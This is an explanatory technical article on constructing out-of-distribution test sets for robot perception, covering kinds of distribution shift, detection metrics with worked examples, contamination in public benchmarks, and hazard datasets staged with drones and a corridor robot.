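# Constructing out-of-distribution test sets for robot perception

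## When is a robot's camera image out of distribution?

Robot perception is the part of a robot's software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as where the floor is, which shape is a person, and how far away the door is. In most current robots, this part is a neural network called the perception model. Engineers train it on many images paired with the correct answers. It then does well on new images that resemble the training images but can fail on others, often while reporting high confidence.

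An out-of-distribution test set is a collection of images that differ from the training images in their source or conditions. Evaluators use one to learn how a robot's vision will behave on unfamiliar input before anyone relies on it. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, assumes that robots in the open world eventually meet situations unlike those in training.

Suppose a wheeled robot patrols the corridors of an office building. Its makers drove it around for two weeks, always in daytime, and labelled five things in the recordings: floor, wall, door, chair and person. In *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) steered a similar real robot, also small and wheeled, through office and university corridors and collected 132,838 frames. They counted tidy, empty corridors as normal. The other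 frames showed 16 kinds of anomaly, from passers-by and water puddles to small screws on the floor, most of which the researchers had staged.

### How two sources of images can differ

A distribution describes which images a source produces and how often. The corridor robot's training distribution describes images taken by one camera in one building, in daylight, during those two weeks. Its deployment distribution describes everything the camera will see at work, including nights, new tenants and burst pipes. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and conditions as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

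The differences fall into a few kinds, which we can distinguish using an image *x* and the right answer for it, *y*.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(*x*), changes while the probability of each label given an image, p(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, a chair becomes a dim grey shape when the corridor lights go off, but its correct label is still "chair". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, attribute such shifts to faulty sensors, weather worse than the designers expected, gaps in the data collection, and owners using a system somewhere new, such as importing a car designed for American roads into Britain.

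In a semantic shift, the content of the image changes. For example, the corridor might contain a stepladder or a visitor's dog, and none of the five labels in the robot's model fits either one.

In label shift, the known classes look the same but appear in different proportions, so p(*y*) changes while p(*x* | *y*) does not. For example, a person might appear in one of every fifty training frames but in one of every three frames recorded during a conference. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. No single image looks odd, but the model's average error can change because the classes it recognizes poorly appear more or less often.

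Authors use these names differently. Hodge and colleagues classify label shift as semantic shift and illustrate it with a new class. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats "semantic" and "label" shift as the same thing. Real deployments also combine several kinds of shift. The conference, for example, may well run into the evening, when the light is different, and include unlabelled objects such as banners and camera tripods.

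### Who draws the line

An image is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to the data a robot was trained on. The dog is OOD for the corridor robot but would be routine for a robot trained in a veterinary clinic. This is uncontroversial, but researchers have not settled how different the image's source must be from the training source. Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no generally agreed definition, and Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that the ambiguity lets researchers believe they have made general progress when their progress is limited to certain cases.

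Two published definitions give very different answers. Sinha and colleagues count test data as OOD whenever their distribution differs from the training distribution. A week of patrols then qualifies even if 99 frames in 100 could pass for training frames. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classification, requires practically all of the new source's probability to lie in a region where the training source has practically none. By that definition the week of patrols is not OOD, though a separate collection of its stepladder frames would be. The looser definition is almost always satisfied, since no two recordings have exactly the same distribution. The stricter one suits whole datasets from other sources better than a week of a robot's recordings.

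In practice, an OOD detector scores each image by how unlike the training data it is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that somebody chose. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) describes a manipulation system that compares what the robot observes with what its internal model predicted, and switches to a recovery mode when the two differ too much. Its designers set the threshold at 0.0002 for stacking blocks, 0.0004 for pouring tea and 0.0012 for pressing a button, so a discrepancy of 0.0005 would trigger recovery in the first two tasks but not in the third.

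Whether an image counts as out of distribution also depends on the robot's job. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* that a patrol robot might need to report an open door that is usually closed, while a delivery robot should ignore it unless it affects the route. The range of the training data is easily confused with the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the makers say the system should work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD, whereas a rare European sign lies inside it but may be so scarce in the training images that the model never learned it. If the corridor robot's specification includes night patrols, night images are likewise inside its ODD but missing from its training data.

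### Two uses of a test set

An evaluator can use an OOD test set to measure how far the perception model's accuracy falls. The evaluator labels the unusual images, runs the model on them and compares the score with the one from the ordinary test set. If the corridor robot finds 96% of chairs by day and 81% at night, the drop is 15 percentage points. This works best for covariate shift, where every image still has a correct answer among the model's labels. The stepladder has no correct label among them, but the evaluator can still check whether the model labeled it as floor.

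The other use is to score an OOD detector, which takes both normal and unusual images. A detector that raised an alarm on every frame would score perfectly on unusual images alone, but its false alarms would make it useless in practice. Normal images show how often the detector correctly raises no alarm, provided they were not used to train or tune it. Zhang and colleagues set aside normal and unusual images for testing, plus a separate batch of each for tuning. In their outlier exposure experiments, Mantegazza and colleagues tested on 46,585 normal and 9,515 anomalous frames, all from different sequences than the training frames.

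Sources differ on whether a night image is out of distribution. OpenOOD v1.5 treats it as normal, reasoning that a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. The Swiss corridor researchers, however, list loss of ambient lighting and a dirty lens among the things a patrol robot should notice. Yang and colleagues' survey suggests asking whether the model is supposed to generalize to such input. Most image classifiers should cope with a change of style or lighting, while a medical system may have good reason to reject any input that differs from its training data. If the corridor robot has to work at night, its night images are normal and any alarm they set off is false. They are out of distribution if the robot is supposed to park itself when the lights go out.

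(Whether the robot as a whole comes through safely is a further question, and for Sinha and colleagues the more important one.)

### Scoring a detector on ten images

Suppose the corridor robot's detector scores five normal and five unusual images, and an evaluator sorts them from most to least suspicious.

| Score | Image | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Stepladder | unusual |
| 0.90 | Dog | unusual |
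| 0.80 | Puddle | unusual |
| 0.70 | Low sun on a polished floor | normal |
| 0.60 | Hanging cable | unusual |
| 0.50 | Two people talking | normal |
| 0.40 | Chair outside an office | normal |
| 0.30 | Closed door | normal |
| 0.20 | Screws on the carpet | unusual |
| 0.10 | Empty corridor | normal |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unusual image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The five unusual and five normal images form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The stepladder, the dog and the puddle each score higher than all five normal images, the cable scores higher than four and the screws score higher than one. The unusual image therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 20/25 = 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The *Challenges* paper reports 0.93 for a drone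 in a factory, 0.86 for a simulated drone in a tunnel and only 0.72 for the wheeled robot in university corridors.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working robot uses only one. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Authors define it in two opposite ways, because some count in-distribution images as positives and others count out-of-distribution images.

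*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats unusual images as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of normal images the detector falsely flags when it catches at least 95% of the unusual ones. With five unusual images, it must catch all five. Catching the screws requires lowering the threshold to 0.20, which also flags four of the five normal images, so FPR95 is 80%.

If the normal images are the positives instead, as in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the detector must let all five of them pass, so the threshold must be just above the sunlit floor's 0.70. Two unusual images, the cable and the screws, also pass. FPR95 is therefore 40%, and here it measures the share of anomalies the detector misses.

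The same detector on the same images can have an FPR95 of 80% or 40%, depending on which class counts as positive. AUROC does not depend on this choice, as long as the score is reversed along with the labels. Image classification work usually treats normal images as positive, while work on anomaly segmentation, which marks unusual objects pixel by pixel, usually treats the anomaly as positive, but this varies even within one benchmark. The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an image classification benchmark, took ID images as positive, and version 1.5 takes OOD images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD the positive class but still fixes the 95% on the ID data. Anyone reading an FPR95 should first check whether the 95% refers to ID or OOD data.

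Another weakness of FPR95 is that a few hard images can determine its value. In the toy set, if the screws had scored 0.65 instead of 0.20, the false-alarm version would have dropped from 80% to 20%.

Average precision (AP) answers a question closer to a guard's experience: when the alarm goes off, how often is it right? Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unusual, and recall is the share of unusual images the detector has flagged so far. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a widely used implementation, computes

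AP = Σ (R*ₙ* − R*ₙ₋₁*) P*ₙ*,

where P*ₙ* and R*ₙ* are precision and recall at the *n*th threshold. With the unusual images as positives, this amounts to walking down the list and noting the precision each time an unusual image appears: 1/1, 2/2, 3/3, then 4/5 at the cable and 5/9 at the screws. The mean of the five is 0.87.

Unlike the other two measures, AP depends on how common anomalies are in the test set. If we replace each normal image with ten that have the same score, the test set has 50 normal images and still five unusual ones. AUROC stays at 0.80 and both versions of FPR95 are unchanged, but AP falls to 0.68. The detector now flags ten sunlit floors before it reaches the cable, so precision is 4/14 at the cable and 5/45 at the screws. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), which tests the detection of strange objects in street scenes, ranks methods by AP because it contains far more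 normal data than anomalies, and it considers measures based on the ROC curve unsuitable. It also reports FPR95, because false positives at a high detection rate matter for safety.

It also means that readers can't interpret an AP value without knowing the share of positives in the test set. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains that an uninformative detector's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to AP, is about equal to that share. The share is 17% in the Swiss corridor test set. It would be far smaller on a quiet night in a real office, so a good AP from the test set would overstate how often the guards can trust an alarm.

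### Where the images come from

All of these calculations take the images as given, and somebody has to find them. There are three places to look.

| Source | Corridor example | Main cost | What the evaluator controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-image set: existing datasets or the web | Downloaded photos of dogs and ladders | Searching, and removing images that contain known classes | Which objects appear; not the camera, the place or the viewpoint |
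| Deployment-gathered set: the robot's own sensors where it will work | Ladders and puddles placed in the real corridor, or met by chance | Robot time, staging, labelling | Camera and place; staged objects, but not chance events |
| Edited-image set: changes to images the robot recorded | A ladder pasted into a recorded frame, or added blur | Editing work, and checking that the result is believable | The object, its position and the strength of the effect |

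Public images are popular largely because of cost. Collecting data with a robot is expensive, as the *Challenges* paper remarks, so researchers on visual anomalies often use existing classification datasets, even though these do not capture how realistic anomalies look next to normal data. Collecting web images also takes effort. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark of unusual objects in driving scenes, has one part with 100 web images gathered over two years. For another part, its creators placed objects in scenes in Switzerland and Germany and took 327 photographs over one year. Editing existing images gives the most control. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), a study of general image classifiers rather than robots, applied blur, noise, snow and brightness changes to images, each at the highest setting on a five-step scale.

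An evaluator wants a fair sample of the deployment distribution, and none of the three provides one. Sinha and colleagues state that developers do not have direct access to that distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that the shifts a model will face are unknown in advance and that test data from them are rarely available. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* calls the set of possible road anomalies "boundless".

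Collecting images where the robot will work comes closest to covering what its camera will see, but it can still miss rare events. Suppose a burst pipe floods the corridor on one patrol in a thousand, independently of other patrols. A trial of 100 patrols then has a 90% chance of including no floods (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The robot's makers would need about 3,000 patrols for a 95% chance of recording at least one. At ten patrols a night, that takes 300 nights for one hazard in one building, and the building's appearance may change in that time.

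## How are test sets built from public image collections?

Evaluators can find photographs of rare scenes, such as flooded corridors, on the web instead of waiting for them to occur. The usual method for building a test set from public images comes from image classification, where a network gives each picture one label. The evaluator chooses the in-distribution (ID) dataset and looks for other public datasets with different classes. The evaluator then removes any pictures that show an ID class, sorts the rest by how closely they resemble the ID classes, and keeps them out of all training and tuning.

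### A worked case with ten classes

Zhang and colleagues follow these steps in OpenOOD v1.5. Their smallest in-distribution dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. They train on its 50,000 training images and divide its test images into 9,000 for the final test and 1,000 for tuning. The out-of-distribution images come from six public datasets: CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (other kinds of objects), MNIST and SVHN (digits), Textures (surface patterns), and Places365 (scenes).

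Choosing classes with different names does not guarantee that the images are out of distribution. The team had to remove 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with CIFAR's classes. For instance, a photograph of a harbor may contain a ship, which is one of CIFAR's ten classes.

The datasets are then sorted into near and far OOD. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near OOD because, like CIFAR-10, they show particular objects, such as bottles and apples. The datasets of digits, patterns and scenes are far OOD. For the corridor robot, a stool would be near OOD, since it resembles a chair, and a burst pipe would be far OOD. CIFAR-100 is also a good test set because both CIFAR collections come from the same larger pool of images, so little besides the classes differs between them.

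Sorting OOD datasets into near and far by meaning failed for ImageNet-1K, a much larger ID dataset, because almost anything resembles one of its 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues instead called a dataset near if existing OOD detectors did badly on it and far if they did well. Near sets on ImageNet are therefore harder than far ones by definition, but the size of the gap is still informative. One leading method, ASH, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the far sets and 0.78 on the near ones with the same classifier, so testing only on far sets would make it look almost perfect.

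The last step is to set aside separate images for tuning the settings that many OOD detectors have. Zhang and colleagues warn that several published methods chose the values that worked best on the test images, or even trained on OOD test images, which made their results too optimistic. A robot's makers cannot tune on the unexpected objects it will encounter. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore reserves 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures from 20 classes for tuning and uses none of those classes in the test.

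Test classes must also be absent from any unusual images that a method learns from during training. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both sets, which turned detecting unknown objects into ordinary classification. Separating the classes does not entirely remove the advantage of training on unusual images. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of such images, had the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 (0.88). Its training outliers had different classes from the Tiny ImageNet test images but looked much like them. On the far-OOD sets it scored 0.81, behind several methods trained without outliers. A high score from a method trained on outliers may therefore mean only that the test outliers resemble the training ones.

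### Known classes in the unusual images

The worst problem with OOD test sets built from public images has been the failure to remove images that contain in-distribution classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of twelve sets that researchers had used as OOD data for ImageNet-1K. In three of the sets, more than half of the inspected images contained an ImageNet-1K class.

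Some of this contamination came from the choice of classes. One set included the class "hayfield", although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other classes did not overlap with ImageNet, but their images contained objects from ImageNet classes. Photographs of the sky had airplanes in them, and many pictures of a striped texture showed a zebra.

The effect on FPR95 is easy to calculate. Take FPR95 with ID images as the positives, so that 95% of them pass. Let *c* be the contaminated share of the OOD set and *f* the true FPR95 on its clean images. If the contaminated images look like ordinary ID images to the detector, 95% of them will pass, as they should. The measured value is then about

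(1 − *c*)*f* + 0.95*c*.

With *f* = 20% and *c* = 30%, the apparent miss rate is 14% + 28.5% = 42.5%, more than twice the true rate. Two-thirds of the detector's apparent mistakes are correct decisions. A perfect detector, with *f* = 0, would appear to miss 28.5% of the unusual images. The table applies the formula to a perfect detector on seven of the sets in the audit.

| OOD set for ImageNet-1K | Images containing a known class | Measured FPR95 of a perfect detector |
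|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 51% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% |

If the OOD images are the positives instead, the same contamination raises the false positive rate more. To catch 95 of every 100 images in a set with 30% contamination, a perfect detector must flag the 70 that are truly OOD and 25 of the 30 that are actually in-distribution. Since it cannot tell those 30 from normal images, it will also flag about 25/30, or 83%, of the normal images. AUROC is affected less. A contaminated image scores higher than a normal one about half the time, so a true AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

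Contamination also distorts comparisons between detectors. It inflates FPR95 by *c*(0.95 − *f*), which is larger for better detectors because their *f* is smaller. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw this when they cleaned their sample of the Species set and tested two scores on one classifier. The false positive rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for the classifier's highest class probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes.

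Contamination can even reverse a ranking, because the formula assumes that a detector recognizes the known objects, and a weak one may not. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a strong network recognized a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted its confidence as an error. A weaker network recognized nothing, and the benchmark counted its low confidence as correct. Suppose the strong detector has *f* = 20% and scores 42.5%, as above. A weaker one with *f* = 30% that lets only half of the contaminated images pass will score 21% + 15% = 36% and look better.

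Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean replacement called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, species records and Wikipedia. The northern elephant seal qualified because it has no external ears, unlike the sea lion, which is an ImageNet class. They then looked at every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses beside it to remind them what it might contain, and removed any image with a partly visible or doubtful ImageNet object. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They argue that no program can do this work for a difficult test set, because it would already have to solve the problem the test poses.

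OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO among its near sets for ImageNet, but its averages still contain a good deal of contamination from SSB-hard, another near set, and Textures, a far set.

Even a short class list can make cleaning harder still. The corridor robot has only five classes, but three of them are floor, wall and door, and almost every indoor photograph contains at least one of these. If OOD images could not show any known class, the evaluator would have hardly any indoor pictures left. The evaluator therefore has to judge individual objects instead of whole images, which requires a different kind of test.

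### Street images against everyday photographs

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognizes and gives the box a class and a confidence. Self-driving cars use these detectors, and the usual test of how they handle unknown objects uses public images. The ID data are street scenes from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and the OOD data are everyday photographs from the general collections COCO and OpenImages. A parallel version replaces BDD100K with Pascal VOC, whose 20 classes include horse, sofa and dining table. The benchmark dates from 2022, and *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) still treats it as the standard. With BDD100K as the ID data, the paper's method reaches an AUROC of 0.95 against COCO and 0.98 against OpenImages.

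The object detector runs on both street images and everyday photographs, and each box it draws with enough confidence gets an OOD score. The evaluator counts every box on a street image as normal and every box on an everyday photograph as unusual. Nobody needs to mark where the unknown objects are, but this method is valid only if the everyday photographs contain none of the known classes.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that these test sets contain some objects from the training classes they were meant to exclude. People appear in them, whole or in part, even though "pedestrian" is a BDD100K class. The version for Pascal VOC had 106 images with people and 142 with dining tables. The tables were missed because the labels listed the spoons, plates and food but not the table underneath.

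A more serious problem is that an object detector may draw no box at all. Trained on BDD100K, the widely used detector Faster R-CNN drew none on 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO photographs. The AUROC excludes those photographs, so for OpenImages it covers only about two-fifths of the test set, even though a car that misses a strange object can be as dangerous as one that mistakes it for something familiar. When the detector does draw a box, the box may not be on the unknown object. In one photograph, it missed several camels and drew a box around something it classified as a car. Rating that box as suspicious improves the AUROC, although the camels remain undetected.

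Montoya and colleagues rebuilt the test set to fix these problems. They used a program to delete images whose labels overlapped with the known classes, then checked the rest by eye for unlabeled objects from those classes. For Pascal VOC, they listed unknown classes that resemble known ones, such as zebra for horse, fox for dog, laptop for television and bed for sofa. They put images containing a listed class into a near split and the others into a far split, and checked these by hand too. They also added new images from COCO and OpenImages, reviewing each one.

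For BDD100K, the only filtering step was removing images with people, and there are no near and far versions. The remaining images are called "farther" because everyday photographs were less similar to street scenes than to Pascal VOC's images, as measured by an image-comparison model. The six splits contain 7,767 images in total.

The next evaluation used the marked positions of the unknown objects. For each object, the system either detects it and flags it as unknown, detects it but assigns it to a known class, or ignores it. The table gives the results on the COCO splits for Faster R-CNN with GEN, an OOD score calculated from the network's class outputs. The share of ignored objects is 100% minus the other two shares.

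| Split | Flagged as unknown | Mistaken for a known class | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (trained on Pascal VOC) | 26% | 14% | 60% |
| Far (trained on Pascal VOC) | 11% | 9% | 80% |
| Farther (trained on BDD100K) | 3% | 2% | 95% |

The network detects zebras more often than kites because zebras look like horses, which it was trained to detect. For the same reason, it more often mislabels zebras as horses. Near-OOD objects are the harder case in image classification, but in object detection they are easier to locate as well as easier to mistake for a known class.

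AUROC reflects almost none of this. On the "farther" split from OpenImages, another score, LaRD, had an AUROC of 0.98 with Faster R-CNN, yet the combined system flagged only 3.4% of the marked unknown objects. LaRD separated the boxes on everyday photographs from the boxes on street scenes very well, but Faster R-CNN put boxes around few of the unknown objects.

The comparison between near and far is sound because both use the same network. The comparison with "farther" is less sound because the network, its training data and its known classes change along with the unknown objects. Results for RT-DETR, a newer object detector, suggest that these changes affect the outcome. With the Mahalanobis score, it flagged 23% of the unknown objects on the near COCO split, 7% on the far split and 25% on the "farther" one. With the simpler class-probability score, it misclassified 3% of near objects and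 15% of "farther" objects as known. Averaged over several networks, both rates fall steadily from near to "farther", but RT-DETR's do not.

Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that the new measures depend on complete labels. A system loses points if it correctly flags a strange object that COCO's annotators never marked. They therefore recommend reporting the new measures alongside AUROC and FPR95.

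### Choosing images by what is unusual about them

All the sets so far change the class of the object. Public images can also test covariate shift, for instance with photographs of chairs lying on their sides. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collects public images for this purpose, though for general computer vision and not for robots. It covers ten classes, including car, chair and sofa, and sorts images by the factor, or nuisance, that makes them unusual: the object's shape, pose or texture, its surroundings ("context"), the weather, or occlusion.

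The researchers searched Google and Baidu with combinations such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman", and discarded images that were unusual in more than one way. They left out the bottle and television classes because they could not find enough suitable images for every nuisance. They made the occlusion images instead by pasting animals, plants and people over existing photographs.

A car in snow is out of distribution only if the training images include no such cars. Three annotators therefore went through the training set, taken from the older PASCAL3D+ collection, and removed images that looked too much like the test images. For shape and pose, the team used existing annotations to divide the images so that the training and test sets did not overlap. The whole effort took about 2,000 hours.

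Removing look-alikes from the training set means retraining the model, so the results apply to the retrained model rather than the one already on the robot. Someone evaluating a finished model would have to remove the look-alikes from the test set instead. The filtering was also incomplete in Zhao and colleagues' own classification experiments, because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which the annotators did not search in the same way.

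The table shows accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and mean average precision for Faster R-CNN. Mean average precision is a box-based form of average precision, averaged over the classes.

| Test images | Classification accuracy | Object detection, mean AP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9% | 40.6% |
| Unusual pose | 76.1% | 30.4% |
| Unusual weather | 71.5% | 28.3% |
| Unusual shape | 68.7% | 34.9% |
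| Unusual texture | 67.6% | 34.6% |
| Unusual context | 65.1% | 27.0% |
| Occlusion | 58.5% | 10.0% |

Unusual poses reduce the classifier's accuracy the least but lower the object detector's score by a quarter. Unusual shapes hurt the classifier more than the object detector. From a single "OOD accuracy", the robot's makers could not see these differences or know what to fix. For example, training with artificially altered images raised the classifier's accuracy in unusual weather by up to four points but left its accuracy on unusual poses unchanged.

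Sorting test images by single nuisances has limits because harmful conditions tend to occur together, and their effects did not simply add up. An unusual pose alone lowered the classifier's accuracy by 7.8 points, and an unusual context alone lowered it by 18.8. If these losses were additive, accuracy with both would have been 57.3%, but it was 43.5%. The ordinary test images also come from PASCAL3D+, while many of the unusual ones come from web searches, so some of each drop may reflect the change of source. Zhao and colleagues could have measured that part by collecting ordinary-looking images from the web for comparison.

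### Letting models choose the images

This method needs a list of known classes, which some newer models don't have. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, is trained on enormous collections of pictures and text. Its makers often keep these collections private, so outsiders can't tell which objects are new to the model. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two other models to select the test items.

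One benchmark starts with labeled images from COCO, from LVIS, which has finer labels, and from two driving datasets, Cityscapes and nuScenes. It pairs each image with the name of something in it. Two models that rate how well a text fits an image, CLIP and BLIP-2, then score every pair. A model flags a pair if the score falls below a threshold or if another class name fits the image better. Pairs that both models flag are "hard", and pairs that only one flags are "simple". After spot checks by people, about 40,000 yes-or-no questions remain. For each pair, the benchmark asks both whether the image contains the object and whether it does not, so the model being tested gains nothing by always answering yes.

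GPT-4o, an older model, answered 92% of the ordinary questions correctly, 73% of the simple ones and 65% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. The nuScenes part uses 6,019 images from the front camera of a moving car, so its viewpoint suits a driving robot, unlike that of the BDD100K benchmark. On this part, Llama 3.2 Vision, also an older model, scored 66% on simple questions and 59% on hard ones.

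These images may not be out of distribution. The flagged objects are mostly common things that have an unusual form or are not the main subject of the picture. A distant pedestrian at the edge of a street scene could be flagged, although a driving model will have seen thousands of them. Lin and colleagues reply that models learn little about such objects because training concentrates on the main subject. They also report that, for 49 of 50 open models, the training data contained matches for at most 5% of a comparable set of pairs. This is evidence that such pairs are rare in general training collections, but only weak evidence that they are rare in the driving footage a company uses to train its own model.

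The selection is also somewhat circular, since images enter the test because models did badly on them. When Lin and colleagues varied the number of models used as selectors, accuracy was lowest with two and recovered with three or four for most of the models they tested. They took this as a sign that two selectors come closest to finding the true OOD images, but it could equally mean that two selectors pick the most difficult ones. In the method's favor, replacing both selectors with others changed the accuracy of four tested models by no more than 2.2 points on COCO images. However, all the selectors were trained similarly, to match pictures to text, and may share weaknesses.

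ImageNet-O, an earlier set for classifiers, shows how selection by a model can go wrong. Its creators looked for pictures from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues consider results on it biased, because the set targets one network and one scoring method. Searching for confident mistakes also tends to turn up pictures in which the network is right, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found a known class in 20% of the set's images.

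Selecting images by text has another drawback for driving, because CLIP and BLIP-2 need a clear name for each object. Lin and colleagues therefore rewrote nuScenes labels such as "human.pedestrian.adult" in plain English. They dropped one label that they judged too vague, so the benchmark contains no questions about debris on the road.

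## How are test sets gathered where the robot works?

Recording with the robot's own camera avoids the viewpoint problem of web photographs, but someone has to put something unusual in front of the camera. Most research groups stage the hazards themselves. They pour a puddle or string up tape, drive the robot towards it and label the frames.

### Tunnels, a factory and a corridor

The Swiss corridor researchers, Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues at the AI institute IDSIA in Lugano, started with drones that inspect aqueduct tunnels. These drones can fly for several kilometers without any contact with their operators. If one crashes, the operators lose it and never find out what it hit. It therefore makes sense for the drone to turn back whenever something looks odd and let people study the images. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (2022) describes three datasets the team built to test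 this kind of caution.

The tunnel dataset comes from a simulator and imitates a test set gathered during deployment. A program generated tunnels with random dimensions, bends, pipes and wiring, and a simulated drone with a spotlight flew down the middle. Some tunnels contained hazards that drones face on real missions: dust stirred up by the rotors, wet ceilings that may drip, and thin hanging roots that can bring a drone down.

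For the factory dataset, a real drone flew through a dark testing facility, where its own spotlight provided almost all the light. A fog machine produced mist, and a strip of signaling tape ran between two walls. For the corridor dataset, an operator steered a wheeled robot with a camera 22.5 cm above the ground through the underground service floor of a university building. The robot encountered water, screws, cellophane, unfamiliar floor mats, people, and cables on the floor and hanging from the ceiling. The researchers also tilted its camera and dirtied the lens.

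| Setting | Training frames (all normal) | Scored test frames | Anomalous share of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tunnel | 72,854 | 57,081 | 40% |
| Factory drone | 4,816 | 6,001 | 53% |
| Corridor robot | 25,844 | 17,971 | 45% |

The researchers left a frame out of the scored test set if they could not see the anomaly clearly. This avoids penalizing a detector for missing a wire that no person could see either. It also removes many of the frames from the robot's approach, when the hazard is still far away and a warning would be most useful, so the scores measure how well a detector finds hazards in plain view.

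The corridor dataset grew to 132,838 frames and 16 anomaly types for the outlier exposure experiments, then to 324,408 frames and 20 types in the version Mantegazza, Xhyra and colleagues (2023) describe in *Hazards&Robots*. They recorded that version in more than 550 sorties through six corridors on two floors of one campus. For a short anomalous video, someone placed an object in the corridor and set the robot down about two meters away. The operator drove towards the object, kept it in view, stopped about 5 cm short of it and backed off. The team repeated the easier setups with different lighting, starting points and placements.

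In the *Challenges* paper, Mantegazza and colleagues classify anomalies by four independent criteria. The first is whether the anomaly is low-level, such as a change in brightness or texture, or high-level, such as a pressure gauge with an unusual reading. The second and third are whether it endangers the robot and whether it matters to the robot's mission. The fourth is whether it is geometric, meaning an ideal depth sensor would detect it, or visible only to a camera. The tape is high-level, dangerous and geometric, while a wet ceiling is low-level, dangerous and non-geometric. The datasets have no labels for mission relevance because the robots had no particular mission.

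The last distinction helps in choosing what to stage. A robot with a good depth sensor will probably find a cardboard box without an OOD detector, but it needs the camera to find a puddle.

### One score for many hazards

The *Challenges* paper reports one overall AUROC for each of its three settings, so large differences between hazards don't show. Results from an earlier detector show how large such differences can be. The detector used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should rebuild unusual ones badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the OOD score. The table gives Mantegazza and colleagues' results for the version that shrinks the whole frame to 64 × 64 pixels, and the number of test frames for each anomaly.

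| Setting | Anomaly | Test frames | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | Wet ceiling | 17,058 | 0.87 |
| Tunnel | Roots | 4,079 | 0.76 |
| Tunnel | Dust | 1,578 | 0.54 |
| Factory | Mist | 2,812 | 0.95 |
| Factory | Tape | 365 | 0.48 |
| Corridor | Camera defect | 1,727 | 1.00 |
| Corridor | Floor mats | 667 | 0.85 |
| Corridor | Cable on floor | 1,820 | 0.70 |
| Corridor | Person | 1,196 | 0.67 |
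| Corridor | Cellophane | 1,658 | 0.66 |
| Corridor | Water | 469 | 0.63 |
| Corridor | Screws | 559 | 0.48 |
| Corridor | Hanging cable | 284 | 0.44 |

This detector scored 0.90 on the factory as a whole. That figure is just the average of the two factory hazards, weighted by their frames:

(2,812 × 0.95 + 365 × 0.48) / 3,177 = 0.90.

Giving mist and tape equal weight would lower the figure to 0.72. The same doubt applies to the 0.93 that the *Challenges* paper reports for a later detector, since 0.99 on mist and 0.50 on tape would produce it.

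Small hazards are detected poorly partly because a thin tape almost vanishes in a 64 × 64 image. The researchers also tried cutting patches from a larger version of the frame, which raised the AUROC for water from 0.63 to 0.81 but lowered it for mist from 0.95 to 0.25. A small patch of mist is nearly featureless, so the autoencoder reconstructs it easily and scores it as more normal than the factory wall.

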